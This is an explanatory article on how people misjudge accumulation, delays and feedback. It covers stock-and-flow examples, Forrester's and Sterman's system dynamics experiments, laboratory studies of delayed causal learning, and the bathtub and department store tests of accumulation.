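# How people misjudge the delayed and accumulating effects of their actions

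## Stocks, flows, delays and feedback

Many things people try to control build up slowly or respond late, such as a shop's stock, a household's savings and mortgage, or a factory that opens three years after a company decides to build it. In these tasks, which researchers call dynamic decision making, each choice changes the situation in which the person makes the next. People do badly at them, and students, engineers and chief executives make the same mistakes. They forget actions already under way, attribute outcomes to the wrong causes, and expect a total to rise and fall with whatever flows into it.

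These mistakes matter most when people must judge an action before its effects appear. A board approving a factory has only a forecast to go on, as does a person rating an AI agent's work months before its consequences are known. If people's forecasts all err in the same direction, asking more people will not cancel the error.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that accumulates over time, such as the water in a tub, the goods in a warehouse or the money in an account. A flow is the rate at which something adds to a stock (the inflow) or drains it (the outflow), and the net flow is inflow minus outflow. A stock is measured in units such as litres or dollars, and a flow in units per period of time, such as litres per minute or dollars per month. People blur this difference in everyday talk, as with government debt and deficits. The debt is a stock and the yearly deficit is the net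 flow into it, so even a smaller deficit adds to the debt.

The level of any stock is a running total:

S(t) = S(t−1) + I(t) − O(t)

Here S(t) is the stock at the end of period t, I(t) is the amount that enters during the period and O(t) is the amount that leaves. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, also give the continuous-time version, in which the stock equals its starting quantity plus the integral of inflow minus outflow, so its rate of change is dS/dt = I − O. They point out that nobody needs calculus to follow the idea, because every stock behaves like water in a tub.

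Suppose a tub holds 20 litres of water and its drain removes a steady 4 litres a minute. Someone opens the tap, then gradually closes it, so that it delivers 10 litres in the first minute, 8 in the second, and so on down to 2 in the fifth.

| Minute | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | Net flow (litres) | Water at end of minute (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | +6 | 26 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | +4 | 30 |
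| 3 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 30 |

A person who watched only the tap would see its flow steadily decline. Yet the water rises by 12 litres in the first three minutes, because the tap still delivers more than the drain removes. The falling inflow only slows the rise. In the fourth minute the two flows match and the level stays constant. The level starts to fall in the fifth minute, when the drain removes more than the tap delivers.

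A stock rises while inflow exceeds outflow, falls while outflow exceeds inflow, and holds steady while they are equal. A stock that rises and then falls therefore peaks when the inflow has dropped to the level of the outflow, which is where the curves cross on a graph of the two flows. If the outflow is constant, the stock grows fastest when the inflow is highest. In the tub, that happens in the first minute, long before the tub is fullest.

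The gap between the curves also shows how far the stock moves. The tub gains 12 litres before the curves cross and loses only 2 between then and the end of the fifth minute, so it finishes 10 litres above its starting level, even though the flow from the tap has fallen by four-fifths. For the tub to return to 20 litres, the drain would then have to remove 10 litres more than the tap supplies.

A stock does have the same shape as its net flow in one case: when the net flow grows exponentially, so does the stock. Cronin and colleagues call this match an accident of exponential growth, and it fails with any departure from that curve. But many economic quantities have grown roughly exponentially for decades, which may be one reason people so seldom get into visible trouble by expecting a total to look like its inflow.

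### Delays and the supply line

Nobody can set the level of a stock directly, so a person who wants more goods in a warehouse has to change a flow and wait. A delay is the time between an action and its effect, or between an effect and the moment someone notices it. The management scholar John Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, allows for both kinds and adds that the length of a delay can vary and that the person's own actions may influence it.

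A shower is a simple example of a delay. When someone turns the tap, the water already in the pipe has to run out before the new mixture reaches them. If they find the water cold, turn the tap towards hot, notice no change and turn it again, the water will soon be hotter than they wanted. With a slow leak under a floor, the delay is in noticing the problem. The damage begins at once, but the stain on the ceiling below appears weeks later.

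The supply line is whatever a person has ordered or set in motion that, because of a delay, has not yet arrived or taken effect. On an electric hob, it is the heat left in the coils, which keeps passing to the pan after the cook switches off the ring. Sterman asks who has never overcooked a meal by ignoring that heat. In the shower, the supply line is the hot water still in the pipe.

He applies one simple rule to two tasks to show what goes wrong when people ignore the supply line. The rule is to check whether a gap remains between the present state and the goal, act if it does, and check again. This works perfectly for hammering a nail, because each blow has its full effect before the carpenter checks again. The carpenter strikes the nail if its head still stands above the board and stops when it is flush.

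For a diner following the same rule, the goal is a full stomach and the gap is hunger. The diner orders, is just as hungry when the waiter passes a few minutes later, and so orders again. The diner stops ordering only when the first plate arrives, and by then the kitchen is preparing several more. The diner has measured the gap correctly every time, but the rule makes no allowance for food already on order.

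Diners do not behave like this, and Sterman does not suggest that they do. A pending order in a restaurant is easy to remember. Heat already in a coil is harder to keep in mind, and in a market where many firms are building at once, each may have no way of knowing what the others have started. A hammer takes effect almost immediately, so there is no supply line worth counting. Whether people account for actions already under way is therefore, as Sterman says, an empirical question in each situation.

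The supply line is also a stock, which new orders add to and deliveries reduce. Its proper size depends on how much a person needs per period and how long delivery takes. In Sterman's example, a retailer who wants 1,000 widgets a week from a supplier that takes six weeks to deliver must always have 6,000 on order. If delivery slowed to twelve weeks, the retailer would need 12,000. An inventory manager therefore has to watch both the goods on the shelf and the goods on order, but only the goods on the shelf are easy to see.

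### Feedback

In this field, feedback is the change in a person's later circumstances that their own earlier actions cause, which is a wider sense than the everyday one of hearing how one has done. For example, a firm that raises its output helps to push down the price of its goods. It may also make labour and materials scarcer and provoke its competitors to respond. The firm then makes its next production decision in a market that it has altered, perhaps without recognising its own part in the change.

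Negative, or balancing, feedback cancels deviations from a goal, as when a bather adjusts the tap whenever the water feels too cold or too hot. Positive, or reinforcing, feedback makes a change grow. When a bank adds unpaid interest to a debt, for example, the larger debt accrues more interest. With a long delay, even a balancing loop may overshoot its goal and the system may become unstable, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Road Maps Glossary*.

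Delay and feedback can also reinforce each other. Suppose the impatient diner's extra orders slow down a small kitchen. The wait gets longer, and the diner, who sees only poor service, has another reason to order again.

### Forrester's notebook and Sterman's experiments

The study of these mistakes grew out of engineering. Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on feedback controls for radar antennae and gun mounts during the Second World War and joined MIT's new school of management in 1956. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalled that people from General Electric were puzzled because their household appliance plants sometimes worked three or four shifts and a few years later had to lay off half their staff. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* places the plants in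 Kentucky and puts the length of the employment cycle at three years. The managers suspected the business cycle but found that explanation unsatisfactory. Forrester asked how the company decided on hiring and inventory, drew up columns in a notebook for inventories, employees and orders, and worked out by hand what those policies would lead the company to do week by week. He found that employment could swing even if customers' orders never changed. The method grew into system dynamics, the study of how stocks, flows, delays and feedback make a system behave as it does. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, treats Forrester's book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) as the field's founding work. Forrester's models had to assume some rule by which managers decide. In the 1980s Sterman, at the same school, began to test such rules by putting people in the manager's place, giving them the same information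 as the model, and letting them decide as they liked.

### Three errors to keep apart

Sterman called what he saw in these experiments misperception of feedback, meaning the failure to allow for delays, for actions under way and for one's own effect on the system. The term covers several mistakes, but not misjudging a total. A person can make any one of these errors without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest. Impatience differs from these errors because someone who chooses a small pleasure today over a larger one next year may foresee both correctly but value the later one less. Psychologists call this temporal discounting.

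People in an early experiment made the diner's mistake of forgetting actions already under way, even though they had much better information. Sterman (1986), in *Testing Behavioral Simulation Models by Direct Experiment*, reported 50 plays of an investment game. The player manages all the firms in an economy that produce capital, meaning machinery and plant. Each turn covers two years, and the player's only decision is how much new capital to order for the sector itself. A tenth of the sector's capital wears out every turn. New capital arrives after a delay, which grows when the sector cannot fill all its orders. The screen shows everything except the future orders of outside customers. Those orders change only once, rising from 450 to 500 units a turn in year 4.

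After that rise, the sector needed 560 units of capital in the long run, up from 500. At the peak, players had built 2,200 on average. In one typical game, the player responded to the new demand by ordering 150 units, where 50 had been enough to replace what wore out. The sector had to produce those 150 units too, so the total demand on the screen rose again. The player responded by ordering still more, and orders reached 500 units by the tenth year. Capacity overtook demand between years 14 and 16. It kept climbing past 1,600 units because earlier orders were still arriving, and the player ordered nothing while the surplus wore out over the next 24 years. The players included economists, scientists and company presidents. Of all the players, 8 per cent brought the sector back to balance within the game's 70 years, and the average score was thirty-one times worse than the best possible.

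Sterman concluded that players ignored the capital on order, failed to anticipate the delay and did not see that their own orders were increasing demand. The results don't show how much each error contributed, since all three lead to the same overbuilding. The players were also making their first attempts and were not paid for good results. After several games, players generally learned to avoid the large swings, but they did much worse once Sterman added a little random variation to the outside orders.

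People misjudge totals even in much simpler systems. A bathtub has no delay, no feedback and nothing on order, so a person who thinks the water level must fall as soon as the tap begins to close has misunderstood only accumulation. Cronin and colleagues call this inability to infer a stock from its flows "stock-flow failure", and they find it in highly educated adults.

Delays can lead people to credit the wrong cause, because by the time an action's effect appears, other things have happened that are closer to the effect and look more like its source. Feedback can do the same, because the consequences of people's own decisions come back to them looking like outside events. Most players of Sterman's beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain, blamed their troubles on wild swings in customer demand, although demand had risen once and then stayed level. When asked how they could do better,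 many wanted better forecasts of customer demand. But Sterman observes that even a perfect forecast would not stop a manager who ignores the supply line from ordering too much.

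## Experiments on the delay between an action and its outcome

To isolate the effect of delay on judgement, psychologists use a simple task. A computer screen shows a button and the outline of a triangle. For two minutes the participant clicks the button as often as they like, and the triangle sometimes lights up. The participant then rates, from 0 to 100, how effective the button is at lighting the triangle. The experimenter controls how often a click works and how long the light takes to follow. There is no penalty for clicking and no reward when the triangle lights up, so the rating should depend only on what the participant believes causes the light.

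### Delays of a few seconds

Contingency is the difference an action makes to the chance of an outcome:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

In 1989 the psychologists Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson tested how temporal contiguity, the closeness in time between an action and its outcome, affects judgments of cause. Three in four clicks of a button lit a triangle, which never lit otherwise, giving a contingency of 0.75. They kept this contingency constant and varied the delay from 0 to 16 seconds. Msetfi, Wade and Murphy (2013) report in *Context and Time in Causal Learning* that a two-second delay significantly lowered participants' ratings of the button's effect. With delays of more than four seconds, participants had no impression that the button was a cause and could not tell a button that usually worked from one that made no difference.

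Greville and Buehner (2012), in *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, also compared a strong cause with a weaker one. Ninety-one undergraduates at Cardiff University tried six buttons for two minutes each. Depending on the button, a click lit a triangle either 75 or 50 per cent of the time, after a delay of 0, 2 or 5 seconds. The triangle also lit by itself at a random moment in every ten-second period, so participants could not assume that they had caused every flash.

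Ratings were considerably higher for the buttons that worked more often, and they fell as the delay increased. Partial eta squared, the proportion of the variation in ratings associated with one factor after excluding the variation explained by the others, was 0.37 for delay and 0.31 for how often the button worked. In this experiment, a delay of a few seconds affected ratings at least as much as whether the button worked half or three-quarters of the time.

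The two factors also interacted. The gap between participants' ratings of the stronger and weaker buttons was wider with no delay than with a delay of 2 or 5 seconds. Delay therefore seems to make strong and weak causes harder to tell apart, besides making both look weaker. The interaction was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.04. Greville and Buehner suggest it may have another explanation, because participants clicked the weaker button more often than the stronger one when there was no delay, and the extra clicks may have affected their ratings. But Shanks and colleagues had found a similar interaction when they compared a working button with one that did nothing.

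A longer delay can lower people's ratings of how much their action caused an outcome without reducing them to zero. Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, had 81 students press the space bar to shoot at invading mushrooms, then rate how much their shots had caused the explosions. The average rating was 65.6 when the explosion came two seconds after the shot and 44.9 when it came six seconds after.

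Greville and Buehner also tested whether impatience explains why some people lose track of delayed causes. They asked the same students to choose between smaller sums of imaginary money now and £200 or £10,000 later. Students who gave up more money to avoid waiting were no more likely to give the delayed buttons lower ratings (r = −0.11), and a second experiment with 71 other people again found no correlation. Performance on two different causal tasks did correlate (r = 0.36), so some people seem more prone than others to lose track of a delayed cause. The comparison with impatience is rough, because participants experienced delays of seconds in the causal tasks but only read about delays of years in the money choices. The results still support treating misattribution and temporal discounting as separate problems.

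### Why a delay weakens the impression of a cause

Closeness in time may be one of the cues people use to judge causation. David Hume listed it among the marks of causation, along with the cause coming first and the effect regularly following it. Msetfi and colleagues describe a mechanism from theories of associative learning, in which an outcome can support only a limited amount of association and everything present at the time competes for a share. When the light comes five seconds after a click, the click is over but the surroundings are still there, so they gain some of the association that would otherwise have gone to the click.

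Memory could also be at fault. Zhang and Rottman (2023) point out in *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours* that by the time an outcome arrives, a person may misremember what they did or not think back to it at all. Other things also happen during the delay, and some researchers blame these more than the delay itself. Suppose someone clicks every two seconds, starting at second 0, and each click lights a triangle five seconds later. The triangle first lights at second 5, but the person has clicked again at seconds 2 and 4, so the light appears one second after a click that didn't cause it.

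Events during the wait do affect the ratings. In some rounds of the mushroom game, the sky turned grey for half a second, shortly after a successful shot. This raised the average rating at the six-second delay from 44.9 to 56.6, but made no difference at two seconds. In a second experiment, in which every explosion came after six seconds, the average rating was 31.0 without the grey sky, 36.7 when it came near the end of the wait and 48.1 when it came near the beginning. Standard associative theories predict that players should attribute the explosion partly to such a signal, and so less to the shot. Alcalá and colleagues think that players instead treated the shot and the signal as a unit. But they had also told players that a flash in the sky might mean that someone's weapon was firing, so players may have taken the signal partly as confirmation of their shot.

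Marc Buehner and his colleagues attribute the low ratings to people's expectations. People who see a button and a light expect the light to come on at once, and when it doesn't, they conclude that the click failed. Someone who knows that the mechanism is slow would wait and match each outcome with the right action. Buehner and Jon May tested this by giving participants reason to expect a delay. For example, a grenade fired at a target several miles away should take time to explode. *When time does not matter* (Bart, Sharavdorj and colleagues, 2024) reports that such knowledge weakened the influence of closeness in time (contiguity) in experiments Buehner and May published in 2002, and overrode it in those they published in 2004.

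Buehner and McGregor (2006) reversed the usual effect of delay, so that a later outcome strengthened people's belief in the cause. Zhang and Rottman (2021), in a conference paper also called *Causal Learning With Delays Up to 21 Hours*, describe the apparatus as a chute with a light that was supposed to come on when a ball reached the bottom. Some participants saw a steep chute and others a gentle one. Those who saw the gentle chute were more convinced that releasing the ball had caused the light when the light came late than when it came too soon for the ball to have reached the bottom. This means that people don't simply lower their rating of a cause with every second of delay.

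People can also learn from experience alone how long to expect an outcome to take. Bart and colleagues had 293 students in Austria and Mongolia press a key that produced a flash, immediately for one group and after 600 milliseconds for the other. After 150 practice trials, the delay began to vary, and the students rated how much control they felt over each flash. Among Austrian students used to an immediate flash, ratings fell by about 8 points on a 100-point scale for every extra 100 milliseconds of delay, while among those used to the delay, they rose by about 3 points. The weaker slope in the delayed group suggests that a shorter delay still added to the feeling of control. The Mongolian students' ratings hardly changed with the delay in either group. Bart and colleagues think this may reflect a different conception of time, but they also acknowledge that 600 milliseconds may not have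 seemed like much of a delay to these students.

Experiments that Greville and Buehner published in 2010 also count against contiguity as the whole explanation. Participants consistently rated causes with a constant delay as more effective than causes with a variable delay, and their ratings tended to fall as the delay became more variable. If only contiguity mattered, variable delays should produce higher ratings. Ratings fall steeply over the first seconds of delay and then level off, so the quick outcomes should raise the average rating more than the slow ones lower it. Suppose the impression of causation is 1/(1 + D), where D is the delay in seconds. A constant delay of 3 seconds gives 1/4, or 0.25. An even mixture of 1-second and 5-second delays has the same average length but gives (1/2 + 1/6)/2, or about 0.33.

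A constant delay presumably helps because people can learn when to look for the outcome. Managers often face delays that vary. In Sterman's investment game, for instance, delivery took longer as orders piled up, so players who ordered heavily made their own results harder to trace.

People's expectations explain more of these findings than a fixed penalty for delay does. This does not rule out associative learning. Msetfi and colleagues note that some associative models now include the timing of events and may be able to account for the effects of knowledge. Each account predicts that someone who knows nothing about the mechanism will underestimate the effect of a slow cause.

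### Delays of hours and learning over weeks

Most important decisions take longer than five seconds to have consequences. Zhang and Rottman tested longer delays by asking participants to imagine taking a medicine, Primadine, that might ease or worsen their arthritis pain. Each day for 16 days, participants learned from their phones whether they had taken the medicine and, about 0, 3, 9 or 21 hours later, whether they were in pain. Before learning the outcome, they predicted it without a reminder about the medicine. For some participants, pain followed on 75 per cent of the days with medicine and 25 per cent of the days without. For the others, the percentages were reversed.

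All the groups learned the relation, but more slowly when the delay was longer. Over the last eight days, predictions depended less on the medicine in the groups with longer delays, and the only significant drop between neighbouring groups was between 3 and 9 hours. In the analysis of 200 participants, the groups with longer delays had largely caught up by the end. The delay had no significant effect on how strongly participants thought the medicine affected pain, how likely they thought pain was the next day with and without it, or whether they would continue to take it. One analysis favoured no effect on these three measures by about 17 to 1 or more, and another by only 2 to 4 to 1. Participants' memory for how often each combination had occurred may have been slightly worse after longer delays.

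So the short-delay result does not hold at this scale, at least for a single cause and a single outcome. Participants in the 1989 experiment lost the connection at a delay of four seconds, while the delay here was 21 hours. The results probably differ because the earlier task left participants more to work out. Someone clicking freely has to decide which click, if any, produced each flash. The phone task had only one possible cause a day, and participants knew when they would learn the outcome. They also wrote a short story about each event, which may have helped them remember it.

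Zhang and Rottman recognise that everyday life is seldom this simple. A person who wakes with a stomach ache has to consider a whole day's meals, a bad night's sleep and any illness going round the office as possible causes. The participants also had 16 chances to learn in little more than a fortnight, whereas an executive who opened a new factory every three years would need 48 years to get as many.

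A related set of experiments spread the learning over weeks without adding a delay between cause and effect. In *The Accuracy of Causal Learning over Long Timeframes*, Willett and Rottman (2021) had 413 people learn from 24 examples, either one after another or one a day on their phones. The causes were either everyday ones, such as cycling to work, or made-up vitamins. Some participants saw data in which the cause raised or lowered the chance of the effect, while others saw data in which it made no difference, for example because the effect occurred on 75 per cent of days whether or not the cause was present. People learned the real relations about as well at one example a day as in the rapid version, and they saw relations that weren't there to about the same extent in both.

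The newest experiments add a second possible cause. In Rottman (2025), *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, participants learned about two causes that tended to occur together, again either in a rapid series or at one example a day. To judge one cause fairly, they had to allow for the other, as a doctor testing two drugs would compare days when a patient took both with days when the patient took only one. Participants could do this over weeks, but their learning fell short of ideal at both speeds. An earlier study by Willett and Rottman had found no sign that people could do it over weeks at all. Participants in the 2025 study also tended to underrate a weaker cause when a stronger one was present.

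Rottman also describes a study that more closely resembles how people make changes in their lives. A cause was absent for several days and then present for several, as when someone starts a course of tablets. Participants judged some of these cases poorly, whether they saw the days in quick succession or lived through them. In these studies, the difficulty of the problem mattered more than the number of days it took. But none of them combined a long delay with several competing causes, as a manager faces when trying to explain last year's sales.

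### How belief in a cause shortens the interval

People who believe that an action caused an event tend to think less time passed between the two. *The influence of perceived causation on judgments of time* (Faro, McGill and Hastie, 2013) reviews this effect over intervals from a fraction of a second to many years. In an experiment by Haggard and colleagues, participants watched a rotating clock hand and reported where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. When the tone followed their own keypress, they placed the press later and the tone earlier than when each occurred alone. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger move instead, the interval seemed longer.

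People also judge historical events to be closer in time when they see them as connected. They saw the launch of Sputnik as connected to the first Moon landing but not to the Woodstock festival, which took place only a month after the landing. They gave shorter estimates for the time between Sputnik and the landing than for the time between Sputnik and Woodstock.

Misjudging a past delay affects what people do next. In an experiment by Faro, participants chewed gum and then learned, falsely, that their performance on an alertness task had improved. Faro told some of them that the gum caused such improvements and others that it did not. Those who believed the gum worked thought it had taken effect faster. They planned to chew it closer to the next task, and after a second piece they waited less time before starting.

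A person who underestimates a delay will also underestimate how much they need on order. If Sterman's widget retailer remembered the six-week delivery time as four weeks, 4,000 widgets on order would seem enough, when the shop needs 6,000. This example is an extrapolation from research on chewing gum, and in the studies that Faro and colleagues tabulate, the longest wait participants experienced themselves was six and a half minutes. The effect also weakened when participants had first written about slow biological processes, such as smoking leading to lung disease. Thinking about how a slow cause works may therefore help people judge its timing, just as it helped Buehner's participants recognise it as a cause.

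### What a button and a light leave out

None of these tasks contains a stock, meaning a quantity that accumulates over time. The triangle lights for a quarter of a second and goes dark, and Monday's pain adds nothing to Tuesday's. At most one action causes each outcome, so participants only have to match actions to outcomes and notice how often the match holds. In contrast, a warehouse's inventory depends on every past delivery and sale, so there may be no single order responsible for its level. Participants also don't have to decide how much to do. If they click an unresponsive button twenty times, the clicks don't add up or change the conditions for the next one.

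*Evidence from the future* (2024) considers gradual outcomes, with people comparing treated and untreated groups over several days. If they go by contiguity, a treatment will seem more harmful when the bad outcomes come early. But people who look at the shape of the effect may project it beyond the last measurement, so they could worry more about harm that appears late and is still growing.

In *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, Davis, Bramley and Rehder (2020) object that research on time and causation has concentrated on momentary events such as explosions and collisions, although economies and ecosystems change continuously. They gave participants a set of moving sliders and asked them to work out which ones influenced which by holding or moving one at a time. Participants learned a good deal but made systematic errors, apparently because they considered the sliders in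 pairs rather than as a whole system. *The Paradox of Time in Dynamic Causal Systems* (2022) reports a later experiment with the same kind of system. When the sliders responded to one another more slowly, people were better at recognising that one slider affected another only through a third, but less accurate about other links.

The sliders change gradually and can form feedback loops, which brings them closer to the systems that managers face. But they do not accumulate as water does in a tub with a steady drain. When a participant holds one slider still, a slider that depends only on it drifts towards a matching level and hovers there, whereas a tub keeps filling as long as its tap delivers more water than its drain removes.

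## Pencil-and-paper tests of accumulation

Researchers test whether people understand accumulation on its own by removing delay and feedback, leaving one stock with one inflow and one outflow. Participants get a graph of the two flows on paper and work out how the stock changes.

### The bathtub and the department store

Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub dynamics*, showed graduate students a picture of a bathtub and a graph of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch how much water the tub held over time. The tub starts with 100 litres and drains at a constant rate. In the easier version, the inflow alternates every four minutes between 25 litres a minute above the outflow and 25 below it. The correct sketch is therefore a zigzag of straight lines, rising from 100 litres to 200, falling back to 100, and repeating.

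In the harder version, the inflow follows a sawtooth. It starts 50 litres a minute above the outflow, falls steadily to 50 below at minute 4, and climbs back by minute 8. It drops below the outflow at minute 2, so the amount of water peaks then, at 150 litres. At minute 4, when the inflow is lowest, the tub still holds the 100 litres it started with. It keeps emptying until minute 6, when it holds 50. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) reports that 36 per cent of graduate students at MIT sketched the sawtooth problem correctly, even with generous marking. Many of the others drew the amount of water as a sawtooth too.

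A sketch can go wrong because someone misreads the graph or makes an arithmetic error, so Sterman devised a task that needs no arithmetic and tests graph reading separately. A graph shows how many people enter and leave a department store in each minute of a half-hour. Participants answer two questions about the flows, saying in which minute the most people entered and in which the most left. These only require finding the highest point on a line. Participants also answer two questions about the stock, saying when the most people were in the store and when the fewest were. They can tick a box to say that the graph does not provide the answer.

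Arrivals peak at minute 4 and departures at minute 21. More people enter than leave each minute through minute 13, so the store keeps filling long after arrivals peak. From minute 14, more people leave than enter. The store is therefore fullest at minute 13, where the graph's lines for people entering and leaving cross.

Because the store fills until minute 13 and empties afterwards, it must be emptiest at the beginning or the end of the half-hour. The area between the lines up to minute 13 represents the people the store gained, and the area after that represents the people it lost. The second area is twice as large. If the store gained 100 people, it then lost 200 and finished with 100 fewer than it had at the start, so it is emptiest at minute 30. The answer doesn't depend on how many people were there to begin with. Comparing the areas by eye is also easy. When Cronin and colleagues asked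 12 members of MIT's support staff which was larger, all of them chose correctly.

Students found the questions about the stock much harder than those about the flows. Cronin and colleagues gave the task to 173 people at the start of a graduate course at MIT, mostly graduate students from MIT and Harvard. All had studied calculus, and 71 per cent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Answers within a minute of the right one counted as correct. 96 per cent found the peak in arrivals and 95 per cent the peak in departures, but only 44 per cent knew when the store was fullest and 31 per cent when it was emptiest.

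Of the students, 29 per cent wrongly thought the store was fullest at minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, and 30 per cent wrongly thought it was emptiest at minute 17, when departures exceeded arrivals by the most. Others ticked the box to say that nobody could tell, 17 per cent for the fullest minute and 25 per cent for the emptiest. Sterman had published almost the same scores in 2002 for 172 students at the same school. The two papers probably describe the same students, so they should not be counted as separate results.

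### Simpler figures and other displays

The original graph contains 60 figures, which may be more than people can keep in mind. Cronin and colleagues gave 271 students in a later class a version that covered 12 minutes instead of half an hour and used smaller numbers. The first three columns below give their figures, and the last two show how to work out the answer.

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | Change since the start |
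|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

Cronin and colleagues treated minute 7 as the fullest and minute 12 as the emptiest. Some students saw the numbers as a line graph, and others saw them as a bar graph, a table or a paragraph of text. If people struggle because they can't read graphs, the table and the text should have helped.

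| Display | Correct on fullest (%) | Correct on emptiest (%) | Wrong answers on fullest that chose the greatest net inflow (%) | Wrong answers on fullest that said nobody could tell (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 52 | 41 | 44 | 48 |
| Bar graph | 69 | 55 | 16 | 68 |
| Table | 54 | 45 | 3 | 58 |
| Text | 47 | 42 | 6 | 48 |

The table and the text did not help with the stock questions, and students who had them made more mistakes on the flow questions than those who had a graph. The bar graph did somewhat better than the line graph, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 for the fullest minute). Students with the short line graph scored 8 to 10 points higher than those with the original 30-minute one, but with only 63 people in the short-graph group, that gap could easily be due to chance. Many people still could not answer when given a simpler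 display, though the experiment does not rule out that the display has some effect.

The display did change which mistakes people made. The widest gap between the lines is easy to see on a line graph, and 44 per cent of the students who were wrong about the fullest minute chose it. Students given a table would have had to subtract to find that gap, and only 3 per cent of those who were wrong chose it. But the students given a table were no better at finding the right answer, and many of them concluded that there wasn't one.

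### Familiar stories, effort and practice

People might understand how a bathtub fills without seeing that a department store works the same way, so Cronin and colleagues gave 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University the original graph with one of three stories. The lines showed people entering and leaving a store, water entering and leaving a bathtub, or the speeds of two cars travelling in the same direction, where the stock is the distance between them. Overall, 28 per cent found when the stock was highest and 26 per cent when it was lowest, with no significant difference between the stories. The groups had only 13 to 18 members, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from a familiar story. But only 3 of the 13 students given the bathtub knew when it was fullest, which suggests that familiarity is not enough.

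An earlier study also found no benefit from a familiar story. In *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, Cronin and Gonzalez (2007) showed 81 students the graph, described as data from either the store or a bank account. They told half the students that researchers would inspect their answers and use them to compare the university with other highly ranked schools, a standard way to make people think harder. In each group, between 29 and 43 per cent answered each stock question correctly, and neither the story nor the warning made a significant difference.

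In a second experiment, Cronin and Gonzalez reduced some of the graphs to five points. In one graph, the two lines rose in parallel, so the store filled or emptied at a constant rate and was fullest at one end and emptiest at the other. Even then, only 37 per cent answered either stock question correctly.

Cronin and colleagues tried a more tangible incentive with 69 undergraduates at George Mason University. They told 32 of the students that they could leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly, but would otherwise have to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16 per cent of this group knew when the store was fullest and 13 per cent knew when it was emptiest, compared with 19 and 22 per cent of the group without the incentive.

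The students with the incentive were then told only which of their answers were wrong, and they tried again. Of the 27 who had been wrong about the fullest minute, 4 got it right on the second attempt. Many could not believe they had made a mistake. After further attempts, the share with the right answer levelled off at 81 per cent for the fullest minute and 84 per cent for the emptiest, and the rest were still stuck when the hour ended. Even these figures may overstate how much the students learned, because a graph has few obvious points to try and some may have reached the right minute by elimination.

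In a further experiment, Cronin and colleagues began by giving 37 George Mason undergraduates a simple exercise. A store starts empty, then ten people enter and five leave in each of five minutes. The students were asked to write down how many people were in the store each minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net flow per minute.

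The students then answered the usual four questions about a five-minute graph. Of those who had done the exercise correctly, 53 per cent knew when the store was fullest and 68 per cent when it was emptiest. Of those who had done it wrongly, nobody knew when it was fullest and one person knew when it was emptiest. The exercise may have helped a little, because 27 per cent of the whole group answered the first of these questions correctly and 38 per cent the second, against 8 and 16 per cent of students from another semester who had not done it. These differences were again just short of significance.

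About half the students could not produce a running total, even though the exercise explicitly asked for one and the sums were easy. This is the strongest evidence that some people lack the idea of accumulation. Many of the other students had a different problem. They could add up a constant net flow but did not know how to use the same idea on a graph where the flows changed.

### The correlation heuristic

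Cronin and colleagues think that people who do not reason from inflow and outflow use what they call the correlation heuristic, the mistaken assumption that a stock has the same pattern over time as its flows. Someone using it on the store task looks for the moment when arrivals most exceed departures and assumes that the store is fullest then. Few people chose the peak in arrivals alone, so most seem to have realised that departures mattered too. They compared the two lines and found the net flow, but then treated it as the stock.

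In their last experiment, Cronin and colleagues asked 282 MIT students to draw the number of people in the store over the whole 30 minutes, because choosing a single minute doesn't show what someone thinks happened during the rest. Each student saw one of eight pairs of flows, with no numbers on the vertical axis, and only the general shape of the drawing had to be right. Overall, 54 per cent drew a correct shape, compared with 83 per cent when both flows were constant and 19 per cent for the hardest pattern, in which departures were constant and arrivals followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71 per cent had exactly the shape of the arrivals or the net flow, or that shape upside down.

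Some of these mistakes are much worse than others. In one version, departures are constant and arrivals rise steadily above them, so the store fills faster and faster and the correct drawing curves upwards. More than half the students got this wrong, and nearly all of those drew a straight rising line. They copied the shape of the line for arrivals, but they knew that the store was filling.

Matching is a more serious error when it reverses the direction of change. In another version, arrivals rise throughout but never exceed departures, so the store empties. About 18 per cent of the technically trained students who saw it drew the store filling up. When arrivals fell but stayed above departures, about 15 per cent drew the store emptying. A larger number of students got the direction right but the shape wrong.

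The shortcut works for exponential growth because the net flow rises by the same proportion every period. For example, a stock might start at 1 and have a net flow that doubles each period.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net flow, doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Stock | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Net flow, rising by 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Stock | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 |

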